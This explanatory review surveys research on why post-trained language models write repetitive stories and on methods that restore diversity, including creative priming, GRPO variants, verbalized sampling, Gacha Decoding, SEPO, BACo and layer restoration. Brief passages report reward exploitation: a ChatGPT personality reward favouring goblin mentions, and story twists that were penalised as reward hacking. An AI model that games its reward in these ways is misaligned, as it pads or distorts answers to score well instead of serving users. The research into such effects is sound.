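For each reward function, only the best response in a group counts. In the earlier example of readers' tastes, 60% of readers preferred an octopus story and 40% preferred one about a drowned town. Suppose each reader is satisfied only by the story they prefer. With two responses, a model that always writes about the octopus satisfies 60% of readers. The best model writes about the octopus 60% of the time and satisfies 76% of readers on average. In larger groups, the best split between the two stories is closer to even, at about 51% and 49% with eight responses.

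During training, each reward function gives credit only to the response it scores highest, and the credit equals that response's lead over the runner-up. If a group contains two equally good octopus stories, neither gets credit from readers who want an octopus, because the other would have satisfied them. This removes the reward for redundancy without needing a classifier or an encoder to detect it.

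GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA mainly on mathematics and artificial tasks, not on stories. In one experiment, four reward functions each accepted correct solutions in a different range of lengths. ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy as ordinary training, which mostly produced solutions of middle length. In another experiment, eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution. ROSA handled these errors better than ordinary training or methods that penalise disagreement between judges.

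Developers could apply the method to fiction by giving each reader, or each group of readers with similar tastes, a separate reward model. But ROSA preserves variety only where readers' tastes differ. If every reader liked the shipwreck and the octopus equally, a model that wrote only shipwrecks would score as well on the objective as one that wrote both. The theory avoids this by giving each correct answer its own reward function, but doing this for stories would require a list of the good ideas in advance.

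## Does rewarding original answers make them common?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. If a story is rewarded for being original, the model becomes more likely to write it again, and each repeat makes it less original. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox. They conclude that developers should train the process that leads to original answers and leave the model that writes those answers unchanged.

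OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar effect in ChatGPT. A reward used to train its playful "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and some of the goblin text ended up in data for later fine-tuning. A single goblin metaphor can be charming, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the reward fell as goblins became common.

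### When an original answer loses its reward

The strength of the paradox depends on what training compares each answer with. Albalak and colleagues measure novelty, which they call deviation, against responses the model wrote before training. Suppose an octopus story is 0.6 away from all of the model's old sea stories. Its novelty score is 0.6 whether the model now writes it 2% or 90% of the time, because the reference set never changes. If training instead compared it with the model's latest output, 90% of which is the same octopus story, its score would be only 0.06.

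Rewards that compare responses within each new group reduce this problem, because the reward for an idea falls as the idea becomes more common. Combining the two rewards weakens this protection. Suppose the model has only two equally good ideas, with novelty scores of 0.6 for the octopus and 0.1 for the shipwreck. With very large groups and no KL penalty, multiplying quality, novelty and difference within the group would lead the model to write octopus stories about 86% of the time. Without the novelty score, the split would be even.

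Developers could also keep updating the record of past answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares bonuses based on past answers with bonuses for difference within a batch. Models trained with the first kind solved more questions and accumulated more different answers over training, while models trained with the second gave more different answers at any one time. In principle, a model rewarded for avoiding its past answers could write only octopus stories now and only stories about drowned towns later, and a model rewarded for variety within a batch could repeat the same small set of stories in every batch. The paper finds that the two bonuses complement each other, though it tests them on reasoning, not fiction.

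### Training a model to give advice

Albalak and colleagues' alternative, creative priming, uses two copies of Qwen3 8B. One learns to write a primer, a short piece of advice about how to approach a particular prompt. The other, the response model, stays frozen. Training works as follows:

1. The primer model writes eight primers for a prompt.
2. The response model receives the prompt with one primer at a time and writes eight responses to each, 64 in all.
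3. Each primer gets a reward based on its responses and its own text.
4. GRPO compares the eight primers' rewards and updates only the primer model.

The reward is a product of six scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Novelty times quality.** Each response's mean distance from eight responses written before training, multiplied by its quality. The score is the average over the primer's eight responses.
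- **Diversity within a primer.** The mean distance between the responses to one primer.
- **Diversity between primers.** Their mean distance from the responses to the other primers.
- **A judge's score for the primer.** A language model checks that it is specific to the prompt, faithful to the request and focused, and that it guides thinking about content without dictating the answer.
- **Difference from other primers for the same prompt.**
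- **Difference from primers for other prompts.** This discourages one generic piece of advice.

Suppose one primer is an instruction to write about an octopus auditing lighthouses, and the responses average 0.45 for novelty times quality but 0.05 for diversity. Another is a suggestion to give an office job to something that lives in the sea, and its responses average 0.36 and 0.30. If the other four scores are equal, the second primer's reward is nearly five times as large. The reward is therefore higher for primers that lead to many original stories than for those that lead to one.

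The paradox could still apply to the primers, because training also makes successful primers more common. Scoring primers on how much they differ from each other counteracts this, and the paradox affects group rewards like these less.

### Results on NoveltyBench

Albalak and colleagues compared priming with two methods that train the response model directly. Diversified GRPO (DGRPO) multiplies a response's quality by its mean distance from the others in its group, while DARLING multiplies it by the share of those others that differ in meaning. They ran each method with and without a novelty reward, then drew 64 responses to each of 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, the test of distinct answers.

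The last column counts only distinct answers that are at least as good as the original model's average for that prompt and at least 0.2 from the nearest of its 64 ordinary responses. Novelty and diversity are on a scale of 100.

| | Novelty | Diversity | Quality | Distinct answers | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 12.3 | 90.5 | 18.1 | |
| Untrained primer | 13.1 | 20.6 | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
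| DGRPO | 14.1 | 26.0 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 10.1 | 11.7 | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Priming | 21.2 | 31.2 | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO with novelty | 25.6 | 34.0 | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING with novelty | 24.7 | 18.0 | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Priming with novelty | 25.0 | 33.4 | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

With the novelty reward, priming gave 39% more novel, good and distinct answers than DARLING and three times as many as DGRPO. It still did better when the researchers varied the thresholds for novelty and quality. Most of the gain came from training the primer model, since an untrained one gave only 4.5 such answers.

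Without the novelty reward, a judge told only to deduct points for faults reduced the count from 16.1 to 10.4, probably because it encouraged safe primers. The two judges gave similar results, 22.8 and 21.5, when the novelty reward was added.

DARLING's results count against a strong version of the paradox. Rewarding the model's responses for novelty raised the number of novel, good and distinct answers from 1.8 to 16.4. This number rose during training, from 1.2 after two passes through the data to 14.7 after six and 16.4 after ten, although diversity peaked after six. The training prompts came from a different dataset from the test prompts, so the model seems to have learned something more general than particular answers.

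### More samples for direct training

Albalak and colleagues tested the paradox mainly by giving DGRPO more responses per prompt during training. They argued that if reinforcing original answers makes them common, reinforcing more of them should not keep improving the results.

| Responses per prompt in training | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 25.6 | 26.9 | 28.0 | 33.5 |
| Diversity | 34.0 | 33.8 | 31.6 | 28.6 |
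| Quality | 77.3 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 69.1 |
| Distinct answers | 33.4 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 24.5 |
| Novel, good and distinct | 7.6 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 9.7 |

Novelty rose while diversity fell, as one would expect if the model were moving from its old answers to a narrower set of new ones. This is the paper's best evidence for the paradox. But the number of novel, good and distinct answers doubled before it fell, and at 64 responses it was still slightly higher than at eight. The researchers didn't scale up priming in the same way, so priming might reach a similar peak.

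A simpler explanation for DGRPO's low quality may be that its answers were very short, averaging 23 tokens compared with 261 for the original model and 141 for priming. Asked for a reputed job, it once answered "leadership, vision, execution". Such short answers can be far from ordinary ones in embedding distance without containing a better idea. The quality score stayed between 76 and 80 even when quality had more weight in the reward. Priming can't retrain the response model to write this tersely, and its answers stayed closest to the original model's in their use of common function words.

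DARLING may also have been at a disadvantage. Albalak and colleagues' GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, which greatly reduced DARLING's diversity in the original DARLING paper. They also multiplied diversity by a raw reward-model score that can be negative. When the score is negative, being different from the group lowers a response's reward.

### How GRPO undercounts diversity

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason why direct training can narrow output. A story that differs from the others in its group earns a diversity bonus and also raises the others' bonuses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each story's reward, so the increase in the others' bonuses counts against the story that caused it.

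Take two stories, each with quality 0.8, and a reward that triples if they differ. An octopus story and a shipwreck story would each earn 2.4, while two identical shipwreck stories would each earn 0.8. In both cases, each story's reward equals the group average, so its advantage is zero and training can't distinguish a varied pair from a repetitive one. In groups of K, GRPO keeps only a fraction of a simple pairwise diversity bonus:

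(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is 0% for two responses, 43% for eight and 49% for 64. Larger groups would therefore do little to correct the problem in DGRPO, although the formula doesn't explain why DGRPO's diversity fell.

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward:

A_i = K × (average reward of the group − average reward without response i)

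Team-GRPO recomputes the rewards of the remaining responses before taking the second average. In tests that rewarded quality and embedding distance, with groups of eight responses, ordinary GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers among ten on NoveltyBench from 4.33 to 3.51, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.55. With groups of two, which need a slightly different baseline, ordinary GRPO gave 2.65 and Team-GRPO gave 4.56.

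Training a model directly on its own varied answers therefore doesn't have to cause collapse. But Team-GRPO mostly preserved the diversity the model started with, and Gao and colleagues did not measure novelty against past output. GRPO's faulty credit assignment also may not explain all of priming's lead, since in Gao and colleagues' exact calculations for a reward like DARLING's, GRPO with groups of eight still reached 96% of Team-GRPO's objective.

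Priming partly avoids this problem for a reason unrelated to the paradox. The score for diversity within a primer depends only on that primer's own responses, so subtracting the other primers' average reward doesn't cancel it. A fairer test would be to train the response model with Team-GRPO and the same novelty reward, then compare it with priming.

### Does the primer teach a process?

Some primers supply content as well as a way of thinking. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression, one primer gives the example of a hand-carved wooden tablet that glows with blue light, and the response describes a hand-carved obsidian tablet with faintly pulsing metal strands. For a dad joke, another primer gives an example with the pattern "I tried to ..., but the only thing I ...", and the response uses the same pattern. The instructions for writing primers prohibit example content, and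 the judge is supposed to mark down primers that dictate the answer, but neither prevented this.

The primer model also repeats itself. Six of the nine example primers begin with "Focus on", which suggests that some repetition has moved from the answers to the advice. That would matter less if similar advice still led to different stories.

Albalak and colleagues also used the directly trained models to write primers for the original Qwen model. The Vendi score of the novel and good responses was 2.8 with DGRPO's primers and 3.2 with DARLING's, compared with 1.5 for the untrained primer model and 4.7 for the trained one. Direct training therefore also made these models better at writing primers, even though they weren't trained to write them.

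A separate adviser can also help with tasks that don't call for creativity. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already used GRPO to train a small model that advises a frozen one. An adviser trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%. The aim in tax calculations is to repeat correct answers, so the creative paradox doesn't arise.

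### Transfer to commercial models

Albalak and colleagues used the primer model they had trained with Qwen to advise four commercial models. They also tested verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several responses and their probabilities. Here they also told the model to favour unlikely responses. Each cell gives the number of distinct answers among 64, then the number that were also novel and good compared with that model's own ordinary responses.

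| | Prompt alone | Verbalized sampling | Priming | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 23.9 / 10.1 | 28.5 / 16.8 | 44.5 / 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 24.5 / 8.2 | 18.4 / 10.4 | 43.5 / 32.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 | 29.4 / 6.3 | 26.8 / 17.9 | 45.7 / 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 24.8 / 7.6 | 32.3 / 21.9 | 45.5 / 29.9 |

Priming gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers as the prompt alone, with equal or higher quality scores. But the prompt alone is a weak baseline, since it doesn't ask for anything unusual. Verbalized sampling, which needs no trained primer model, gave more distinct answers than priming on two of the four models. Priming's advantage is clearer once poor and ordinary answers are excluded, especially on the GPT models, where verbalized sampling lowered quality by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

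Asking a model in general terms to be creative probably wouldn't work as well as either method. According to a SoylentNews account of their study, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that a system prompt of this kind made commercial models' answers only slightly more varied. But Albalak and colleagues did not test such a prompt or pair the commercial models with an untrained primer model, so the transfer results don't show how much of the gain came from training.

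Priming also requires more computation. In the main tests, every response needed its own primer, so 64 responses required 64 primers and 64 further calls to the response model. Combining priming with verbalized sampling reduced this to eight primers and eight calls, with eight responses from each call. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure the extra time or money.

The training reward and the final measure both depend on novelty, quality and diversity. Only DARLING's training used a classifier like the one that counts distinct answers, so this overlap doesn't give priming an advantage over DARLING in that count.

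No human readers judged the outputs, and automated scores are a weak substitute for judging originality. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings of research ideas from 6,749 scientists and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists.

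## How much diversity can be recovered when the model is sampled?

Creative priming leaves the model that writes the stories unchanged, but developers still have to train an adviser. Other methods need no training and instead change how an existing model samples words, what the prompt asks for, or how much the base model contributes. These methods can work only if post-training has made the octopus story rare rather than impossible.

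### Temperature and cut-offs

The oldest of these methods is to raise the sampling temperature T. At each step, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher temperatures flatten it.

Suppose one token decides whether a sea story is about a shipwreck (98%) or an octopus (2%). Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 helps, changing the split to 93% and 7%. But collapse is often more severe. On some of the prompts described at the start, the favoured option led by 14 nats. A temperature of 1.5 divides that lead by 1.5, leaving 9.3 nats, or odds of more than 11,000 to one.

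The same temperature applies to every other token in the story. Suppose three suitable words elsewhere have probabilities of about 50%, 30% and 20%, while 10,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.1% between them. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable tokens' share rises to about 13%. Raising the temperature therefore makes the wording more random, and then incoherent, long before it brings back a heavily suppressed idea.

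Min-p sampling removes the unsuitable tokens. It keeps a token v only if

p(v) ≥ p_min × p(most probable token)

With p_min at 0.1 and a top probability of 50%, the cut-off is 5%, so min-p keeps the three suitable words and removes the other 10,000. But when the shipwreck has a probability of 98%, the cut-off is 9.8%, and min-p removes the octopus. Top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, has the same problem. If the total is 95%, it keeps only the shipwreck.

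*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling methods on three small open models and four tasks, using a language model as the judge. Min-p scored 1.78 out of 5 for diversity, slightly below the 1.92 for ordinary sampling. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature on stories by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and measured diversity as the average Vendi score over eight features, including premise, setting and tone. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased diversity from 6.45 to 7.06, but quality fell from 12.8 to 11.5 out of 20. Among stories that reached 95% of the model's usual quality for the prompt, diversity rose only from 6.26 to 6.32. At a temperature of 5, with the choice limited to the 20 most probable tokens, almost no stories reached that quality threshold.

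### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead. The standard prompt is an instruction to give five responses, each with a probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, the instruction is to give only responses with a probability below 10%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, but that which reply is typical depends on the prompt. The typical reply to a request for one coffee joke is the pun about the mugged coffee. The typical reply to a request for five is a list of different jokes, since repeating one joke five times would be odd. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, they argue, the typical reply approximates the distribution the model had learned before typicality bias sharpened it in post-training.

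One test asked models to name US states. When asked for one state at a time, models kept returning California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities for the states, the averages over ten replies were close to the states' frequencies in a public collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also reports that models that collapse over separate calls can describe the intended distribution correctly in one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cautions that restoring diversity is a different goal from matching a stated distribution. Someone who wants ten story plots usually needs only variety.

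The main experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct prompting. When asked to continue "Without a goodbye", a directly prompted model wrote three stories in which Elara vanishes and leaves Liam behind. With verbalized sampling, it wrote stories about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

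Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems across the training stages of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with direct prompting and about 30% with verbalized sampling, so verbalized sampling recovered a little over half of the lost diversity.

Asking for a list without probabilities produces some of these gains. Human raters scored pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Stories scored 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the probabilities seem to matter more for stories than for jokes.

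Larger models benefited more from verbalized sampling. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions, and its standard prompt lowered their quality less. In Chen and colleagues' tests on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the method cut quality from 3.72 to 2.35 out of 5.

Geng and colleagues later tested both kinds of list on newer models and tuned the number of responses per list. On everyday chat requests, plain lists gave more diverse responses than verbalized sampling on all four models in their main comparison. On stories, verbalized sampling did better because the quality of the plain lists fell too far. The table shows story results from 256 responses per prompt, where "good stories" are those that pass the 95% quality bar.

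| | Opus 4.8: diversity | Quality (of 20) | Diversity of good stories | GPT-5.5: diversity | Quality (of 20) | Diversity of good stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 5.62 | 15.2 | 5.53 | 5.37 | 15.5 | 5.27 |
| Plain list | 9.67 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 13.7 | 6.63 |
| Verbalized sampling | 8.31 | 14.1 | 6.91 | 8.71 | 15.6 | 8.18 |
| Random persona in the prompt | 8.84 | 15.7 | 8.37 | 7.09 | 15.6 | 6.73 |
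| Gacha Decoding | 11.92 | 17.3 | 11.84 | 11.13 | 17.5 | 11.10 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity among good stories by 25% on Opus 4.8 and 55% on GPT-5.5, but by only 3% on GPT-OSS 120B. These gains are smaller than those Zhang and colleagues reported, although the measures differ. The model can avoid repetition among the five stories in one reply but not across separate replies, so the method should help less as the number of replies grows.

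Users can also switch models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models to list as many answers as they could to real chat requests. The score was the total quality of the distinct answers among 50, divided by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%, and picking the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%. A program trained to guess the best model from the request alone scored 26.3%.

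### Leaving the choice to dice

Gacha Decoding, the last row of the table above, uses the model to list possibilities and a random number generator to choose between them. For a story, it works as follows:

1. The model names four decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting or the narrator.
2. For the first decision, it lists at least 32 options, and the program picks one at random.
3. It lists options for each later decision in light of the earlier choices, and the program again picks one.
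4. It proposes several complete plans, the program picks one, and the model writes the story.

Four lists of 32 options allow more than a million combinations. An unlikely early choice also leads to options that would not appear in a general list. For example, if a dice roll selects a lighthouse office as the setting, the next list may well include an octopus who works as an auditor.

The dice are essential to the method. When Geng and colleagues told Opus 4.8 to choose at random from its own lists instead, diversity among good stories fell from 10.08 to 6.75, because the model tended to pick options near the middle. With the dice, the method barely needs random token sampling. When GPT-OSS always chose its most probable token, diversity fell only from 9.44 to 9.20, while diversity under verbalized sampling fell from 4.49 to 0.65.

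The story prompt names the eight features that the diversity score measures, so the model can vary those features directly. The other prompting methods used the same information, which makes the comparison fair, but the score may still overstate how different the stories would seem to a reader. The method also needs about seven model calls per story.

### Evolving a set of system prompts

An easier way to add randomness from outside the model is to write several system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) and pick one at random for each response. But differently worded prompts can produce the same kind of story. For example, an instruction to write like a hard-boiled detective adds little variety to a set that already includes one for film noir.

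Chen and colleagues' method, SEPO (system prompt ensemble optimization), therefore compares what the prompts make the model do. It builds a set of ten prompts, one per round:

1. A second language model writes new prompts by revising earlier candidates, which a program has grouped so that the revisions start from different kinds of prompt.
2. A judge scores responses to each candidate, and the program drops candidates below a quality threshold.
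3. The program estimates how far each remaining candidate changes the model's token probabilities, compared with the default prompt and with each prompt already chosen. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the compromise between forward and reverse KL.
4. It adds the candidate whose nearest neighbour in that group is farthest away.

The last step applies marginal diversity to prompts. Including the default prompt in the comparison pushes the set away from the model's usual answers, which is meant to raise novelty. The program estimates divergence from only the first 32 tokens of each response, so a prompt could score well just by changing how stories open.

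The table shows scores from 1 to 5, averaged over three models and four tasks, one of which is mathematics. The scores come from a different judge than the one used in the search.

| | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Min-p | 3.75 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Asking for a different answer each turn | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
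| Ten system prompts without the search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

SEPO scored about 1.5 points higher than ordinary sampling for diversity and 2.3 points higher for novelty, but 0.4 points lower for quality. The novelty gain looks larger than it is because the judge compared responses with the same model's ordinary output, which puts ordinary sampling at the bottom of the scale. Ten system prompts that a model wrote without any search gave about two-thirds of the diversity gain and nearly nine-tenths of the novelty gain, with a smaller loss of quality.

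SEPO's search adds something beyond extra attempts. It used 640 calls to the prompt-writing model, so for comparison Chen and colleagues generated 640 independent prompts and chose the ten that differed most in wording. On open-ended chat requests to Qwen3 1.7B, SEPO scored 1.13 points higher for diversity than those ten prompts and 0.33 lower for quality. But choosing from the 640 prompts by their effect on the model, without revising any, gave a larger share of responses that were both good and novel (51.5%, compared with 48.1% for SEPO).

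Developers can run the search on a small model and reuse the prompts on a larger one. The prompts found for Qwen3 1.7B raised Qwen3 32B's diversity by 1.28 points and its novelty by 2.09, and lowered quality by 0.11. Chen and colleagues did not have human readers judge any of these results.

### Switching to the base model within a sentence

Where the base model is available, a program can draw on its range directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, run a base model and its instruct model side by side and choose between them as the text grows. Their best version, BACo with two rules, works like this:

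- If the instruct model's most probable next token is punctuation or formatting, the instruct model writes it.
- Otherwise, the base model writes the token if its own highest probability is below a threshold γ, and the instruct model writes it if not.

In a story that begins "The lighthouse was run by", the base model may give no next word a probability above 10%. That is below a γ of 0.2, so the base model chooses who runs the lighthouse. Near the end of a familiar phrase, its top probability rises above γ, and the instruct model takes over. With a higher γ, the base model writes more of the text. In practice, it contributes most near the start, where the story's premise and characters are still undecided.

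Wang and colleagues varied each method's settings, plotted diversity against quality, and measured the area under the curve. Changing the instruct model's temperature gave an average area of 0.269 on measures of wording but only 0.104 on measures of meaning. BACo gave 0.445 and 0.360, so its advantage over temperature was larger for meaning than for wording.

The switching rule may matter less than access to the base model. On NoveltyBench, choosing between the models at random gave an average area of 0.451, close to the 0.474 of the best rule, although random switching produced far fewer of the best trade-offs when diversity was measured by meaning. Switching between two instruct models, with no base model, gave 0.014.

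Four human raters found BACo's set of answers more diverse than the instruct model's in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on real chat requests, though they agreed only modestly about diversity. They also rated the quality of BACo's answers higher, at 4.04 out of 5 compared with 2.83 on NoveltyBench, even though a reward model had scored the two almost equally.

The method worked less well when Sahu and colleagues tried it on stories. It raised LLM-GED, which measures how much plots differ, for two models and lowered it for two others. The method can also end a text too early when γ is high, because either model may produce the end-of-text token.

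### Returning some layers to their earlier weights

Running two models takes extra memory and time. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) avoids this by combining them into one. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the base and instruct versions have the same number. The paper's method, Selective Layer Restoration, replaces one continuous block of the instruct model's layers with the corresponding layers from the base model.

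To find the block, they use a task that takes no judgement to score, such as producing a random whole number from 0 to 5 and nothing else. The quality of a block is the total probability that the combined model gives to valid answers. Its diversity is the entropy of the distribution over those answers. They try every possible block, discard any whose quality is below 90% of the instruct model's, and keep the one with the highest diversity. The search takes 30 minutes to an hour on one graphics card. It selected 6 layers for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 for Qwen2.5 7B and 11 for Gemma 2 9B.

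Blocks chosen with random digits and letters also worked for creative writing. On poems, stories and jokes, embedding diversity rose by 42.5% on average and judged quality fell by 2.1% (3.0% for stories). Averaging the two models' weights in every layer did worse, raising diversity by 27.3% and lowering quality by 6.0%. On factual questions with many correct answers, restoring a block of the same size at the start of the stack changed little, and restoring one at the end could reduce accuracy.

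The restored model takes no more compute to run than the original. But the layers that make a model's stories less varied may also hold other things it learned in training, and none of the three kinds of task tested whether the restored model still refuses harmful requests. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method could work differently on larger ones.

### Training the switching into one model

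CreativeInstruct also produces a single model, but does so by training. Sahu and colleagues first had BACo write three responses to each of 4,000 writing prompts. They placed opening and closing markers around each passage that came from the base model, and around each passage where the two models gave nearly equal probabilities. They then fine-tuned the instruct model on the marked responses. The trained model produces the markers itself as it writes, so it controls where its style loosens and where it returns to its usual one.

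The table compares each instruct model with its CreativeInstruct version on stories. Relevance is out of 5 and writing quality is out of 10.

| | Plot distance (LLM-GED) | Vendi score | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 → 0.545 | 2.91 → 4.75 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 → 0.523 | 2.68 → 4.17 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 → 0.483 | 2.36 → 3.36 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
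| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.26 → 3.93 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 → 0.478 | 2.52 → 3.29 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Diversity rose on every model, but the gain in plot distance ranged from 49% on Llama to 3% on Qwen3 32B. The paper's introduction reports a 63% gain in structural diversity for Llama, which matches the gain in Vendi score, not plot distance. Names also became more varied, with the share of distinct proper nouns among Llama's stories for the same prompt rising from 18% to 37%.

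Relevance fell on all five models, while writing quality rose on all but Qwen3 32B, where it fell. Qwen3 32B has no public base version, so Sahu and colleagues trained it on text from the older, weaker Qwen2.5 32B pair. It may have learned some of that pair's faults.

In the human evaluation described earlier, readers judged the trained Llama's stories more creative than the original's 70.3% of the time, a significant preference. Their judgements of quality were too inconsistent to show whether the loss of relevance bothered them.

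CreativeInstruct also beat BACo, the method that generated its training data. On Llama, BACo's plot distance was 0.374, barely above the instruct model's. Fine-tuning on BACo's text without the markers raised plot distance to 0.523, so most of the gain comes from the fine-tuning. The markers improved quality more than diversity. On Qwen2.5 7B, they raised relevance from 2.76 to 3.84.

### Choosing between sampling and training

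The methods differ most in what they cost for each answer and what access they need.

| | Work done once | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and min-p | None | None | Sampling settings |
| Verbalized sampling | None | Little, if the user wants all the answers | Any model |
| Gacha Decoding | None | About seven calls instead of one | Any model |
| SEPO | 640 calls to write prompts, plus testing | A longer prompt | Token probabilities for the search, then only the system prompt |
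| BACo | None | A second model running | Token probabilities of both models |
| Selective Layer Restoration | Up to an hour's search | None | Both models' weights |
| CreativeInstruct | 12,000 responses and fine-tuning | The markers | The instruct model's weights, and a base model for the data |

For users of commercial models, prompting is often the only option. Geng and colleagues couldn't change the temperature of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 with reasoning mode on. Prompting is also the easiest method to reverse. Someone can ask for ten varied plots and then, in the next message, for one reliable answer about tax. A change to the weights affects both requests, unless the developer keeps two models or, as with CreativeInstruct, trains an adapter that can be switched off.

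Training for diversity is better when a developer serves a very large number of answers, because the cost of each stays about the same. It also helps people who ask for one story and would otherwise get the same one as thousands of others without knowing it. Verbalized sampling does little for them unless the application requests several stories behind the scenes and shows one at random, and the developer then pays to generate all of them.

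The two approaches can be combined. Zhang and colleagues further improved the trade-off on poems by combining verbalized sampling with a higher temperature. Selective Layer Restoration still increased the diversity of creative writing at a temperature of 1.5, and it added to the gains from verbalized sampling on factual questions with many correct answers. More varied models may also be better starting points for later training. CreativeInstruct's version of Qwen3 8B and the original both initially solved about 43% of one set of competition mathematics problems. After the same reinforcement learning, CreativeInstruct's version solved 47.8% and the original solved 43.8%.

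These combinations mostly start from models with ordinary post-training, which suppresses much of the base model's diversity. A model trained with ReDiPO or DARLING has already regained some of that diversity, so asking it for a list may add less.

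## Does the added diversity go deeper than wording?

Many of the gains so far are in embedding distance or the number of distinct answers, and a model can raise both without changing the kind of story it tells. Suppose ten stories about the sea have different settings and heroes, but each opens with someone alone at dawn, moves through grief and ends in quiet hope. An encoder would place the stories some distance apart, and a classifier might count most of them as distinct, but a person reading them in a row would probably notice the pattern by the fourth story.

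### Emotional arcs and openings

A workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, looks for such patterns in stories' emotional arcs (how the mood changes from beginning to end) and types of opening. It reports that diversity in both still collapses in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences only implicit in the data.

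The earlier arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model uses four types of opening equally often, and raters slightly prefer one of them, picking it over each of the others 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal model uses that opening 71% of the time, even though raters weren't asked about openings. A diversity reward based on whole-text embeddings would do little to prevent this as long as the stories differed in other ways.

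*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists story patterns that it penalises as exploits of a reward model. In one, a guilty hero learns from a third party that the harm they did secretly saved many lives. In another, the story repeats a line from the prompt as a refrain. A model could use the same twist in stories set in a monastery, a submarine and a space station, and they could still score as diverse on embedding distance.

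Post-training also narrows the emotional range within a story. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off the endings of human-written stories and had four checkpoints of OLMo 32B continue them. A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence. The table shows results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

| | Human endings | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
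| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Sadness and warmth changed much less after supervised fine-tuning, so post-training didn't suppress every emotion. Post-training also made the model less responsive to the story it was continuing. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity varied by 17.8 percentage points across *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing site in the human endings, but by only 3.3 in the final model's.

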